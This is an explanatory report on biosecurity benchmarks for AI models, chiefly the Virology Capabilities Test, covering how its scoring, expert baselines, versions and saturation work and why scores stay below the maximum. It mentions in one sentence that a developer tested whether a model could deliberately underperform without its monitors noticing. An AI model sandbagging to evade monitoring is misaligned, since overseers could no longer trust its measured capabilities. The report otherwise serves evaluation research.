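# Virology and Biosecurity Evaluations of AI Models: Why Scores Stay Below the Maximum and How the Tests Are Handled

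## Biology tests for AI models and the two meanings of saturation

Biosecurity evaluations test whether an AI model knows enough biology, or can do enough biological work, to help someone cause serious harm. AI developers run them before releasing a model, and so do outside evaluators such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Most are sets of exam questions, and many concern viruses because most agents that could start a pandemic are viruses.

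OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, scores 55.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's test of troubleshooting in virology laboratory work, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1 percent, with internet access and on questions from their own sub-areas. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model had already outscored 94 percent of the experts in 2025. So a model can beat nearly every specialist who took the test and still get more than 40 percent of the questions wrong. On most of the older, more general biology tests, the best models come close to full marks. Developers and commentators call both situations saturation, but the word means something different in each.

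### Two worries behind the tests

Evaluators consider two kinds of harm. In the first, a novice uses a model to make a threat that specialists already know how to make. In the second, an expert uses a model to make something new. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes wider access to existing threats from the opening of new areas of biology, and OpenAI assigns each a separate risk level. Question-and-answer tests are mostly relevant to the novice case. For the expert case, OpenAI relies on biological design tasks in which a model has to predict experimental results.

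Nearly all the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate research but could also help someone who wants to cause harm. Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they altered a small open model to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Its score on their hazardous-knowledge questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. The model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost most of its introductory virology, because the method could not remove the dangerous part of virology without also removing the ordinary part.

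OpenAI's working hypothesis is that the main obstacle for novices is a lack of wet-lab skill (skill in physical laboratory work) rather than a shortage of facts. They especially lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing or from colleagues and rarely write down. OpenAI's question-writers set out to test this knowledge. To answer some of their questions, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field; for others, only someone who has tried the procedure would know the answer. An exam can test such knowledge only to the extent that it can be put into words. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that multiple-choice tests generally miss physical skill at the bench, though they suspect that sceptics make somewhat too much of it.

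A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. To compare models with people, they also collect an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test under stated conditions. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts behind several of SecureBio's baselines had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The 22.1 percent expert baseline on the VCT therefore reflects virologists working alone with limited time. Virologists who could consult colleagues, as they do in a laboratory, would presumably score higher.

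The meaning of "above expert level" also varies between tests with the statistic used to set the expert baseline. For the VCT, OpenAI treats a score above 31 percent, roughly the experts' 80th percentile, as a warning sign. For its own 60-question test of tacit knowledge, it uses the experts' most common answer to each question, which gives a threshold of 80 percent. Pooling answers cancels out individual mistakes, so a "consensus" baseline is usually much more demanding than an average one.

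### Four general tests

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a four-choice exam from 2020 that covers many academic subjects. Its biology part, called MMLU-Bio, includes college biology and virology. Its makers wanted a broad measure of what language models know, not a test of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues used MMLU as the control in their experiment because the altered model should do as well on it as before.

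GPQA-Bio is the biology portion of a harder exam, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-choice questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field scored only 34 percent, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the subject scored 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding questions they later identified as flawed. These figures cover the three sciences together. Evaluators often use only the Diamond subset, the 198 hardest questions, on which GPT-4 scored 39 percent when the benchmark came out. GPQA measures difficult scientific reasoning, and it too was designed without regard to danger.

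The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of 4,157 four-choice questions meant to measure dangerous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li and colleagues count 1,520 biology questions, while Ho and Berg worked with a set of 1,273. Publishing dangerous questions would have defeated the purpose, so the writers asked instead about precursors to dangerous knowledge, neighbouring topics and individual components. Two additional specialists checked each biology question for sensitive content, and the team removed 122. The two models in the study scored about the same on those 122 as on the public questions. This is reasonable evidence that scores on the public questions can stand in for scores on sensitive ones, at least for models of that size and date.

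Li and colleagues built WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge and to serve as a target for "unlearning", the removal of such knowledge from a trained model. In their view, a model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one that scores well may still be unable to put what it knows together in the right order. Ho and Berg also criticize the questions, many of which they think resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work.

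FutureHouse, a research organisation, built LAB-Bench (the Language Agent Biology Benchmark) to test whether AI systems could be useful assistants to working biologists. Its multiple-choice questions cover handling DNA and protein sequences, planning cloning work, reading figures and repairing laboratory protocols. For the protocol questions, called ProtocolQA, FutureHouse put errors into published procedures and had the candidate find what went wrong. Ho and Berg doubt that invented errors resemble the ones people make. They also note that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct published version, which makes it hard to say what skill the exercise measures. LAB-Bench seems a sensible enough test of usefulness to an honest biologist, but it measures risk only indirectly.

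### Two meanings of one word

Score saturation means the best models are so near the highest attainable score that the test can no longer tell them apart. That score is usually a little under 100 percent, because any large question set has some wrong or disputed answers in its key. Threshold saturation means models have passed the expert level set as a warning line, so the test can no longer show that a model is below it.

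Three tests from OpenAI's card for Astra show how a test can be saturated in one sense but not the other. For one of them, OpenAI took 108 questions from ProtocolQA, removed the answer options and required a short written answer to each.

| Test | Astra's score | Warning line | Score saturation | Threshold saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (400 questions) | 84.8% | none set | largely | no |
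| VCT | 55.8% | 31% | no | yes |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 54% | no | no |

Astra declined to answer some questions on the VCT and ProtocolQA, and the scores here count those as wrong. OpenAI also reports scores that count them as right, 63.1 percent on the VCT and 45.4 percent on ProtocolQA. Using those scores would not change any of the entries.

The "no" for WMDP needs a caveat, because OpenAI has not set a warning line for that test. Models have outscored human experts on most tests of this kind, so a line at expert level on WMDP would very likely have been crossed already. OpenAI's card reports a WMDP score only because the company used the questions to test whether a model could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. A hypothetical test shows more clearly how scores can stop rising without crossing a warning line. If one in ten answers in the key were wrong,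 no model answering honestly could score much above 90 percent. If the developer had set its warning line at 95 percent, the best models would cluster just under 90 and never reach it.

The practical consequences differ as well. A test with score saturation can no longer show which model knows more. OpenAI gives the same 84.8 percent on WMDP for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test doesn't show which of the two knows more biology. The VCT can still measure differences between models, and its best score has risen by 12 points since June 2025, when it was 43.8 percent. But nobody can now conclude from a leading model's VCT result that the model knows less about virology troubleshooting than a virologist does, which is the most useful conclusion a safety test can support.

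People who work on these tests mix up the two meanings. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the VCT as saturated in its card for Claude 4 because the model had exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg called this a likely mistake, because the top score at the time was still far from perfect and SecureBio had reviewed the questions too carefully for half of them to be unanswerable. The two sides may not have disagreed about the facts, since the model had passed the expert threshold while the top score remained well below the maximum. Ho and Berg also mix up the meanings. They write in their opening summary that the publicly described benchmarks "have all rapidly saturated", then name the VCT as the exception a few paragraphs later.

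The ambiguity has lasted into 2026. TroubleshootingBench is an OpenAI test of 156 short-answer questions, based on protocols that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work. Astra scored 48.4 percent on it, while the 80th percentile of experts scored 36.4 percent. OpenAI believes that the test "may be approaching saturation" and is considering retiring it. This probably refers to the threshold rather than the maximum score, since Astra got more than half the answers wrong. Its score could be near the maximum only if a great many of the questions have no answer that a grader would accept.

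### Where the general tests stand

Ho and Berg published the best-known comparison of these tests in June 2025 for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies and plotted model scores over time on the publicly described benchmarks, including MMLU-Bio, GPQA-Bio, WMDP and several parts of LAB-Bench. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts. Two years later, they scored clearly above the experts and were approaching a perfect score on most of the tests. Of the three benchmarks that companies cited most often, Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, but not the VCT, where the top score was 43.8 percent, by OpenAI's o3.

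They took poor results on such benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but called good results "ambiguous" because exams leave out so much of real laboratory work. They gave the VCT more weight than the other two because it is hard and aims to test tacit knowledge about viruses, but they remained sceptical that high exam scores mean a model would really help an amateur. That caution seems right, and it is also a reason to worry less about the saturation of the general tests, MMLU-Bio and GPQA-Bio, which were never measures of danger and on which full marks show mainly that a model has learned its biology.

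The comparison is now more than a year old, and scores have kept moving in the same direction. In a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team described many biology evaluations as "pretty much saturated". SecureBio has since opened a public dashboard of its scores, covering more than three years and nine model companies, and reports that frontier models have passed human-expert baselines and are still improving. WMDP left little room for improvement from the start. Li and colleagues measured 76.3 percent on its biology questions in early 2024, with an open model that was modest even then. Astra's 84.8 percent comes from a sample of 400 questions that OpenAI does not break down by subject, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a gain of eight or nine points is small given how much models changed over that period.

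The multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA belongs to a benchmark that Ho and Berg already considered largely saturated in 2025. Without the answer options, a much newer model scores 41 percent, below the stronger scientists. Both versions cover the same subject matter, so the near-maximum scores on ProtocolQA were due in good part to the multiple-choice format.

Models have nearly maxed out four-choice exams in general biology, but not SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. It has 200 questions on routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, with no special focus on viruses, and uses the same strict scoring rule as the VCT, which gives credit only for selecting every true statement and no false one. Reflection, which develops open-weight models (models that anyone can download, run and modify), tested 13 such models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They scored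 between 43.2 and 59.3 percent, while the median expert scored below 33 percent. On the text-only questions of the VCT's second version, the best of the same 13 models scored 56.4 percent and the experts 21.1 percent. With the same scoring rule, the best scores on general laboratory biology and on virology were therefore within three points of each other, though the strongest closed models might do better on molecular biology.

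## How the Virology Capabilities Test is built and scored

SecureBio published the VCT in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. The test has 322 questions on practical virology. They focus on troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. SecureBio also modelled its molecular biology test on the VCT.

### What went in and what stayed out

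The questions cover isolating viruses, genetically modifying them, growing tissue in culture and troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio chose methods in these areas that have dual-use potential. It left out general molecular biology methods and anything overtly hazardous.

Leaving out the general methods keeps the score specific to virology, because a model could otherwise earn many of its points with techniques that every molecular biologist learns. Leaving out hazardous material limits the harm if questions leak, but it also means that the VCT, like WMDP, measures danger only indirectly. A perfect score would show that a model can troubleshoot work with viruses, but it would not show that the skill carries over to the material SecureBio left out. The argument that it does carry over seems fairly strong, since much of the craft of growing and handling viruses is the same for harmless and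 harmful ones.

Virologists with a PhD or working towards one wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* labels the questions "important", "difficult", "validated" and "multimodal". These labels make more sense as standards for the whole set than as four categories of question, which is how the article treats them, because every question went through peer review. "Important" means that a competent laboratory researcher needs the knowledge, while "difficult" means that a question takes deeper, specialist knowledge. These two standards are in tension, because if competent researchers need this knowledge, it is odd that specialists get fewer than a quarter of the questions right. The scoring rule explains much of that low score.

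Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail and lists four to ten statements about it, any number of which may be true. The candidate has to pick out all the true ones. A hypothetical question might describe cultured cells that died two days early, show a photograph of the dish, and offer seven statements about the likely cause and the best next step.

Images matter because people in a laboratory judge many things by eye, such as whether cells look healthy. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on another developer's model, puts the text-only part of the test at 101 questions, so about two thirds of the 322 must come with an image. Those questions are presumably harder to look up, because a picture is hard to type into a search engine. Still, images don't seem to explain why people find the test hard, since experts scored about the same on the text-only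 questions of the second version as on the full original.

### The virologists' scores and OpenAI's warning line

The 22.1 percent average comes from 36 virologists, none of whom had seen the questions before. Models usually take the test under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues gave them each question once, with no worked examples, and Reflection also withheld all tools. A model without tools cannot look anything up, while the virologists could search the literature. But they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and had to work alone, so it is hard to say whether the conditions favour the models or the virologists overall.

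No expert answered the whole test, so SecureBio compares a model with each expert only on the questions that expert answered. On this measure, OpenAI's o3 outscored 34 of the 36 virologists (94 percent).

OpenAI derives its warning line from the same experts' scores, but in a different way. SecureBio's paper put the 78th percentile of those scores at 30.8 percent. OpenAI rounded this up to 31 percent and uses it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Using the 78th percentile for the 80th makes little difference, because each person in a group of 36 accounts for nearly three percentile points, so the two percentiles are less than one virologist apart.

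The small number of questions per expert is a bigger problem. Suppose every expert had the same underlying accuracy of 22.1 percent and answered 20 questions. Luck alone would put the 80th percentile of their scores at 30 percent, almost exactly where OpenAI drew its line. Twenty is an invented number, but SecureBio's experts sometimes answer very few questions. On another of its tests, the only expert whom a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not outperform had answered two. So part of the gap between 22.1 and 31 percent is probably due to chance, and a virologist whose real skill is at the 80th percentile would likely score somewhat below 31 percent on the full test. This would matter for a model that scored 28 percent, but it no longer affects OpenAI's conclusion, because Astra is almost 25 points above the line.

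The line also came too late to serve as a warning. The launch scores eWeek lists for six models are all above 31 percent, the lowest being 33.6 percent for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The launch announcement, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, notes that for many months before SecureBio's test could confirm it, the public had been using models that beat the experts, and gives this as a reason to test models more rigorously before launch.

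### How one wrong statement costs the whole question

In its *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection writes the scoring rule as a formula. For question i, let Sᵢ be the set of true statements and Ŝᵢ the set that the candidate selects. With N questions in total,

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two sets are identical and as 0 if they differ in any way. Every question has equal weight.

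If a question has seven statements, A to G, and only A, C and F are true, a candidate must select exactly those three to get the point in the headline score. A candidate who selects only A and C gets nothing, and neither does one who selects B, D, E and G, misjudging all seven statements. To distinguish such answers, Zhang and colleagues also calculated an edit distance, the number of selections a candidate would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. It is 1 for the first wrong answer and 7 for the second.

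Such a strict rule also makes scores sensitive to details unrelated to virology. The testing software that Reflection used gives models a template for the final line of their answer, with a dollar sign marking where the letters go. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software recorded their clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before scoring. Without that fix, those models' scores would have been too low.

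Scores under this rule look low because a candidate must judge every statement in a question correctly, which becomes less likely as the number of statements grows. Suppose a candidate judges each statement correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting all n statements in a question right is then pⁿ. A candidate who judges 90 percent of statements correctly would score 66 percent on questions with four statements and 35 percent on questions with ten.

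Reversing the formula gives the accuracy per statement implied by a score. Seven is a reasonable starting value because it is the midpoint between four and ten.

| | Score | Accuracy per statement if n = 4 | If n = 7 | If n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet access | 5.1% | 48% | 65% | 74% |
| Virologists (mean) | 22.1% | 69% | 81% | 86% |
| OpenAI's warning line | 31% | 75% | 85% | 89% |
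| Astra | 55.8% | 86% | 92% | 94% |

The novices had little or no laboratory experience. Zhang and colleagues gave them a sample of the questions and up to an hour and a half to answer each one.

With n = 7, the virologists are right about 81 percent of statements, which is plausible for specialists answering difficult questions in their own field, and Astra is right about 92 percent. Astra's test score is two and a half times the virologists', but its accuracy per statement is only 11 percentage points higher. It makes less than half as many mistakes, about 8 per 100 statements compared with the virologists' 19.

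Guessing scores much lower on the VCT than the 25 percent it would average on a four-choice exam. Someone who tossed a coin for every statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 (6.25 percent) and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024 (about 0.1 percent). If the VCT had equal numbers of questions of each length, a coin-tosser would average just under 2 percent, so the novices' 5.1 percent is only a little better than guessing.

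The table simplifies by assuming an average of seven statements per question and independent errors. The real average may differ, and errors are surely not independent. A virologist who recognises what went wrong in an experiment will tend to get all the statements right, while one who misreads the situation will get several wrong. When errors cluster like this, a candidate earns more full marks than pⁿ predicts, so the true accuracy per statement is lower than the table shows. In the extreme case, a candidate would know some questions completely and guess at random on every statement in the rest. With seven statements per question, the virologists would then be right about 61 percent of statements and Astra about 78 percent. The true figures presumably lie between these and the table's. Either way, Astra makes far fewer mistakes than the virologists but still makes many.

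The VCT's strict scoring can understate how useful a model would be to a person. It gives no credit for being right about six explanations out of seven, though a colleague who did that would be a real help. On the other hand, one bad piece of advice can ruin weeks of laboratory work, and a novice would have trouble telling which piece is wrong. Strict scoring also leaves room to measure progress, which an easier format may not.

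### The same test with one answer to choose

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the safety reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. All three companies used some form of the VCT, but Anthropic used multiple-response scoring while OpenAI and Google had their models choose a single answer, so the three companies' scores were not comparable.

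In OpenAI's single-answer version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggested that the newer model knew no more about virology than the older one. When SecureBio then tested both with multiple-response scoring, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. By the formula above, with seven statements, those scores correspond to about 86 and 89 percent accuracy per statement, so the strict rule widened a difference of roughly three points to nine.

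Reed and colleagues suggest that 59 percent may have been the saturation point of the easier format. That would be a strange ceiling, since it would mean that around four questions in ten had no single answer that a good candidate could be expected to find. Chance could explain at least part of the tie. With about 320 questions, a score of 59 percent has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus five points, and OpenAI's report gave no confidence intervals. The comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI used an early variant of the VCT with slightly different questions. But the drop from 59 percent to 35 and 44 percent is much too large for that difference to be a likely cause, so most of it must come from the format.

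The virologists took only the multiple-response version, so their score of 22.1 percent can be fairly compared only with scores under the same rule. Comparing it with a single-answer score of 59 percent exaggerates the model's lead. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro results for scale, they warned in the caption that the experts had taken the harder version.

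### Why some reports count 279 questions

Reflection counts 279 questions in the VCT instead of 322 because it used VCT-V2, a second version that SecureBio released on July 24, 2026. This version has 172 questions with images and 107 without. If the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is right that the first version had 101 text-only questions, the other 221 had images. The number of image questions therefore fell by 49 while the number of text-only questions rose by six, so SecureBio must have written new questions or rewritten some old ones without their images. It may have removed questions because their images were ambiguous, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't explain why SecureBio revised the test.

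The change makes recent scores harder to compare. OpenAI's card for Astra dates from September 2026, after the second version came out, but still describes a set of 322 questions. The best of Reflection's open-weight models scored slightly higher than Astra, but it answered the text-only questions of the second version, while Astra answered the original set with its images. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the open model is better at virology. Comparing VCT scores across reports requires checking the version, the use of images and the answer format first.

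### SecureBio's companion tests

SecureBio has built three other question-and-answer tests that cover areas the VCT does not. Its *2025 in Review* describes them as non-public tests of separate capabilities that matter for real-world misuse.

| Test | Questions | Format | Experts' mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 322, or 279 in the second version | Multiple-response, many with images | 22.1% |
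| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | 200 | Multiple-response, text only | 32.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 100 | Multiple-response, text only | 31.0% |
| World Class Biology (WCB) | 96 | Written answers, text only | below 14% |

The MBCT covers the general methods that SecureBio kept out of the VCT. An expert panel named the techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs, such as cutting DNA with enzymes, putting it into bacteria and detecting proteins. The MBCT is useful as background because a model that cannot handle routine methods is unlikely to help much with advanced ones.

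The HPCT covers much the same techniques as the VCT but applies them to human pathogens that biosecurity experts considered especially worrying if misused, including some influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. It is therefore closer to the actual threat, and some models decline to answer many of its questions. It also offers a rough check on whether skill on the VCT carries over to more dangerous agents. Experts did better on the HPCT than on the VCT, and all 13 of Reflection's models scored between 48 and 61 percent, at least as well as they tended to do on virology in general. Neither people nor models seem to find laboratory questions harder because the pathogen is more dangerous, which supports using the VCT as a stand-in, at least for knowledge that an exam can test.

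It is unclear why experts scored higher on the HPCT (31.0 percent) than on the VCT (22.1 percent). The HPCT's lack of images doesn't seem to explain the gap, since experts did no better on the VCT's text-only questions. With seven statements per question, the gap corresponds to only about four percentage points of accuracy per statement. Slightly easier questions, or experts better matched to the questions, could produce a difference of that size.

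SecureBio wrote World Class Biology (WCB) to measure advanced knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world possess, in areas such as experimental design and drawing conclusions about one species from data on another. It groups its 96 questions into 46 research scenarios, each with one to six related questions. The candidate writes an answer instead of choosing from a set of statements, and a grader checks it against a rubric that lists what a correct answer must contain and which scientific errors it must avoid. Zhang and colleagues allowed their participants up to six hours for each WCB task, four times as long as for a task from the other three tests.

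WCB requires written answers, so a candidate has to think of the right explanation, whereas the VCT lets a candidate recognise it in a list of statements. This makes WCB more relevant to the worry about experts making something new than to the worry about novices repeating what specialists already know. Written answers also add a source of error, because grading them takes judgement. Reflection used three open-weight language models as a jury and counted an answer as correct if a majority accepted it. A different jury could score the same answers differently, which cannot happen on the multiple-response tests once the software has read the letters correctly.

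## Why virology scores remain below the maximum

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 59 percent on the VCT in July 2026, which appears to be the highest result so far on the full test. There are several possible reasons why scores remain below the maximum, each with different implications. If the strict scoring rule holds scores down, models know more virology than their scores suggest. If developers have left virology out of the training data, models know less than they otherwise would, and the low scores are good news. If the answer key contains many mistakes, scores can't rise much further, and the test is closer to score saturation than it looks.

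### Scores since April 2025

Anthropic's results come from two system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, also gives a score for Claude Mythos 5. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives an approximate score for that model's successor. All the scores in the table use multiple-response scoring, and none is text-only.

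| Model | Date | Score | Who ran the test, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48.3% | Anthropic, with search tools, best of several versions |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio, average of at least ten runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio, without OpenAI's Codex agent software |
| Claude Mythos 5 | by July 2026 | 56% | Anthropic |
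| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 59% | Anthropic, best of several versions |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% | OpenAI, counting refusals as wrong |

Small differences in the table mean little. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model taken during training, including "helpful-only" versions without the training to refuse, and reports the highest score, which chance can raise slightly. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0 percent, plus or minus 0.3, over at least ten runs. If that margin is a standard error, single runs vary by about one point, and the best of five equally capable snapshots would beat their average by about the same amount. Astra, by contrast, lost points on questions it declined to answer. The three-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra is therefore weak evidence about which of them knows more virology.

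The best score has risen unevenly, by about 15 points in 15 months. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored 47.7, 48.3 and 47 percent, and Anthropic's next models then scored 56 and 59 percent. Similar scores from several models therefore aren't good evidence of a ceiling, and this includes the top scores that now cluster between 54 and 59 percent.

### Strict scoring

A model fails a question if it misjudges a single statement, so even a fairly accurate model fails many questions. With seven statements per question and independent errors, o3's score corresponds to 11 mistakes per 100 statements and Opus 5's to about 7. To score 90 percent, a model could make only 1.5 mistakes per 100 statements, about a fifth as many as Opus 5. The rule also slows the remaining progress toward the maximum. If the next generation of models cut its mistakes by a third, as happened between o3 and Opus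 5, it would score about 71 percent, and the generation after that about 80.

By this arithmetic, a model that is usually right could score in the fifties under strict scoring. Comparing the same model's scores on other subjects under the same rule can test whether this happens. If the difficulty lay in virology, models should do much better on general molecular biology.

SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 allow that comparison because its molecular biology test (MBCT) and human pathogen test (HPCT) both use the VCT's scoring rule. Refusals had little effect on it, since GPT-5.5 answered every question on the VCT and MBCT and declined only 0.1 percent of the HPCT. The VCT includes images, while the other two tests are text-only. The *Beam Model Technical Report* removes that difference by using only the text questions from the VCT's second version. The table gives the report's results for Reflection's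 model, Beam, and for Kimi K3, another open-weight model.

| Model | VCT | MBCT | HPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% (with images) | 56.2% | 64.7% |
| Beam | 52.0% (text only) | 48.5% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% (text only) | 59.3% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored only four points higher on molecular biology than on virology. Its margins of error, at most half a point, cover variation between runs but not chance differences in which questions SecureBio wrote. With 322 questions on one test and 200 on the other, those differences alone could produce a gap of up to about nine points. GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly larger gap, scoring about 54 percent on the VCT and 60 percent on the MBCT.

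The open-weight models differ in which subject they score lower on. Kimi K3 scored nine points higher on molecular biology than on virology, while Beam scored three and a half points higher on virology. GLM-5.2, which had the best virology score of the 13 models at 56.4 percent, scored no more than 52.3 percent on molecular biology. If virology were a special weakness of language models, all of them should have scored lower on it.

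The HPCT, also a virology test, is stronger evidence against such a weakness, because GPT-5.5 did better on it than on the other two tests. It scored almost 13 points higher on the HPCT than on the VCT, a gap slightly larger than the choice of questions would normally produce. Beam and Kimi K3 also did best on the HPCT.

So most of the gap between VCT scores and full marks seems to come from something the three tests share. Strict scoring is the obvious candidate, but all three also cover practical laboratory troubleshooting, and a model that was weak at troubleshooting in general would do poorly on all of them under any scoring rule. The comparison shows that virology is not the main problem, but it cannot separate the effect of the scoring from the difficulty of troubleshooting.

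The best evidence for the effect of scoring alone is that o3 fell from 59 percent in the single-answer format to 44 percent under the strict rule. That drop is larger than any plausible difference between virology and molecular biology. Strict scoring is the best-supported explanation for a substantial part of the shortfall, but saying it explains all of it would be an overstatement, since o3 was also far from full marks in the easier format.

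A model can score low even on a test that doesn't cover virology or use strict multiple-response scoring. Astra scored 41.4 percent on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which asks about common published procedures. OpenAI describes the errors in these procedures as "egregious", but without answer options Astra usually failed to find the expected fix.

### Images

About two thirds of the questions in the first version of the VCT include an image, so a model that reads photographs of cells or gels poorly would lose points even if it knew the virology. This could explain part of the gap between GPT-5.5's scores on the VCT and the HPCT, which has no images.

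The open-weight results suggest that this effect is limited. Beam answered only text questions on both tests and still scored nine points lower on the VCT. Kimi K3 scored nine and a half points lower, and GLM-5.2 scored four points lower. Something other than images must have made the VCT questions harder for these models. Experts had a gap of about the same size, so the VCT's questions may be somewhat more difficult.

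Scores aren't close to the maximum even on questions without images. The best open-weight model scored 56.4 percent on the text questions. Stronger closed models might do better, but images could explain their whole shortfall only if they answered nearly all the text questions correctly. For Astra, a perfect score on the 101 text questions in the first version would imply about 36 percent on the 221 questions with images, and no published result suggests so large a gap.

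Some direct evidence suggests that recent models read scientific images well. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. One showed the model two figures from an unpublished study, and it correctly interpreted both figures and their significance. Two figures are a small sample, and a finished figure is easier to read than a snapshot of a culture dish. SecureBio also plotted models' scores on the VCT's text-only questions separately, which makes it possible to measure the effect of images for GPT-5.5 and competing models. On this evidence, images probably lower models' scores by a few points at most.

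### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Language models learn mainly from text, so they may have had little chance to learn the tacit knowledge that the VCT aims to test. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than half the questions even with search tools, and virologists with internet access missed more than three quarters. Candidates evidently can't look up most of the answers in the time they have.

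Astra scores higher on OpenAI's test of unpublished procedures than on its test of published ones. If missing sources were the main obstacle, models should do better on the published procedures.

| Test | Procedures | Errors | Astra | Experts' 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | common and published | egregious | 41.4% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | not available online | subtle or realistic | 48.4% | 36.4% |

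Scientists who based a TroubleshootingBench procedure on a published one had to substantially change at least several steps. They then introduced errors, such as a poor technique for homogenizing a sample. The experts found questions about these unpublished procedures harder than questions about published ones, but Astra did slightly better on them. It scored about 13 points below the strong experts on published procedures and 12 points above them on unpublished ones.

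This counts somewhat against the idea that models fail because nobody has written the knowledge down, but it doesn't refute it. Different people wrote the two tests' questions, different experts took them, and the choice of questions alone could produce the seven-point difference between Astra's scores. Strong scientists also miss nearly half of ProtocolQA's questions about egregious errors, so some of those questions probably have more than one reasonable fix, of which the grader accepts only one. Even so, a severe shortage of written knowledge should have had some visible effect on the scores in the expected direction.

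Results from OpenAI's unpublished 60-question test of tacit knowledge support the same conclusion. Astra scored 63.3 percent, or 90 percent if its 16 refusals count as correct. It got 38 of the other 44 questions right (86 percent), with four options to choose from on each.

That figure is close to what the VCT implies after allowing for guessing. A candidate who knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest would score k + (1 − k)/4 on a four-choice test, so a score of 86 percent implies that k is about 82 percent. For true-or-false statements, the formula is k + (1 − k)/2, so Astra's estimated 92 percent per statement on the VCT implies a k of 84 percent. The match is partly luck, since the VCT estimate assumes seven statements with independent errors, and Astra may have declined the hardest of the 60 questions. But a score of 56 percent on one test and 86 percent on another can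 reflect much the same level of knowledge.

In SecureBio's knowledge tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 percent on World Class Biology (WCB), which covers very rare knowledge, but only 60 percent on the MBCT, which covers routine laboratory methods. Rarity alone clearly doesn't determine how hard a question is for a model. The result is consistent with models handling advanced reasoning better than ordinary practical experience, but the two tests also use different answer formats and graders. A lack of written sources may well lower models' VCT scores somewhat, but this is still a conjecture, and the available comparisons give little support for it as the main cause.

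### Hidden questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in understanding. MMLU and WMDP are public, so their questions may be in training data. SecureBio keeps the VCT's questions from the public, but Anthropic notes that the major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The companies whose models take the test can therefore see the questions.

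Secrecy could therefore explain part of the gap between public exam scores and VCT scores, but only because the public scores would be too high. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't make the VCT scores too low, since a model that knew enough could still answer a question it had never seen.

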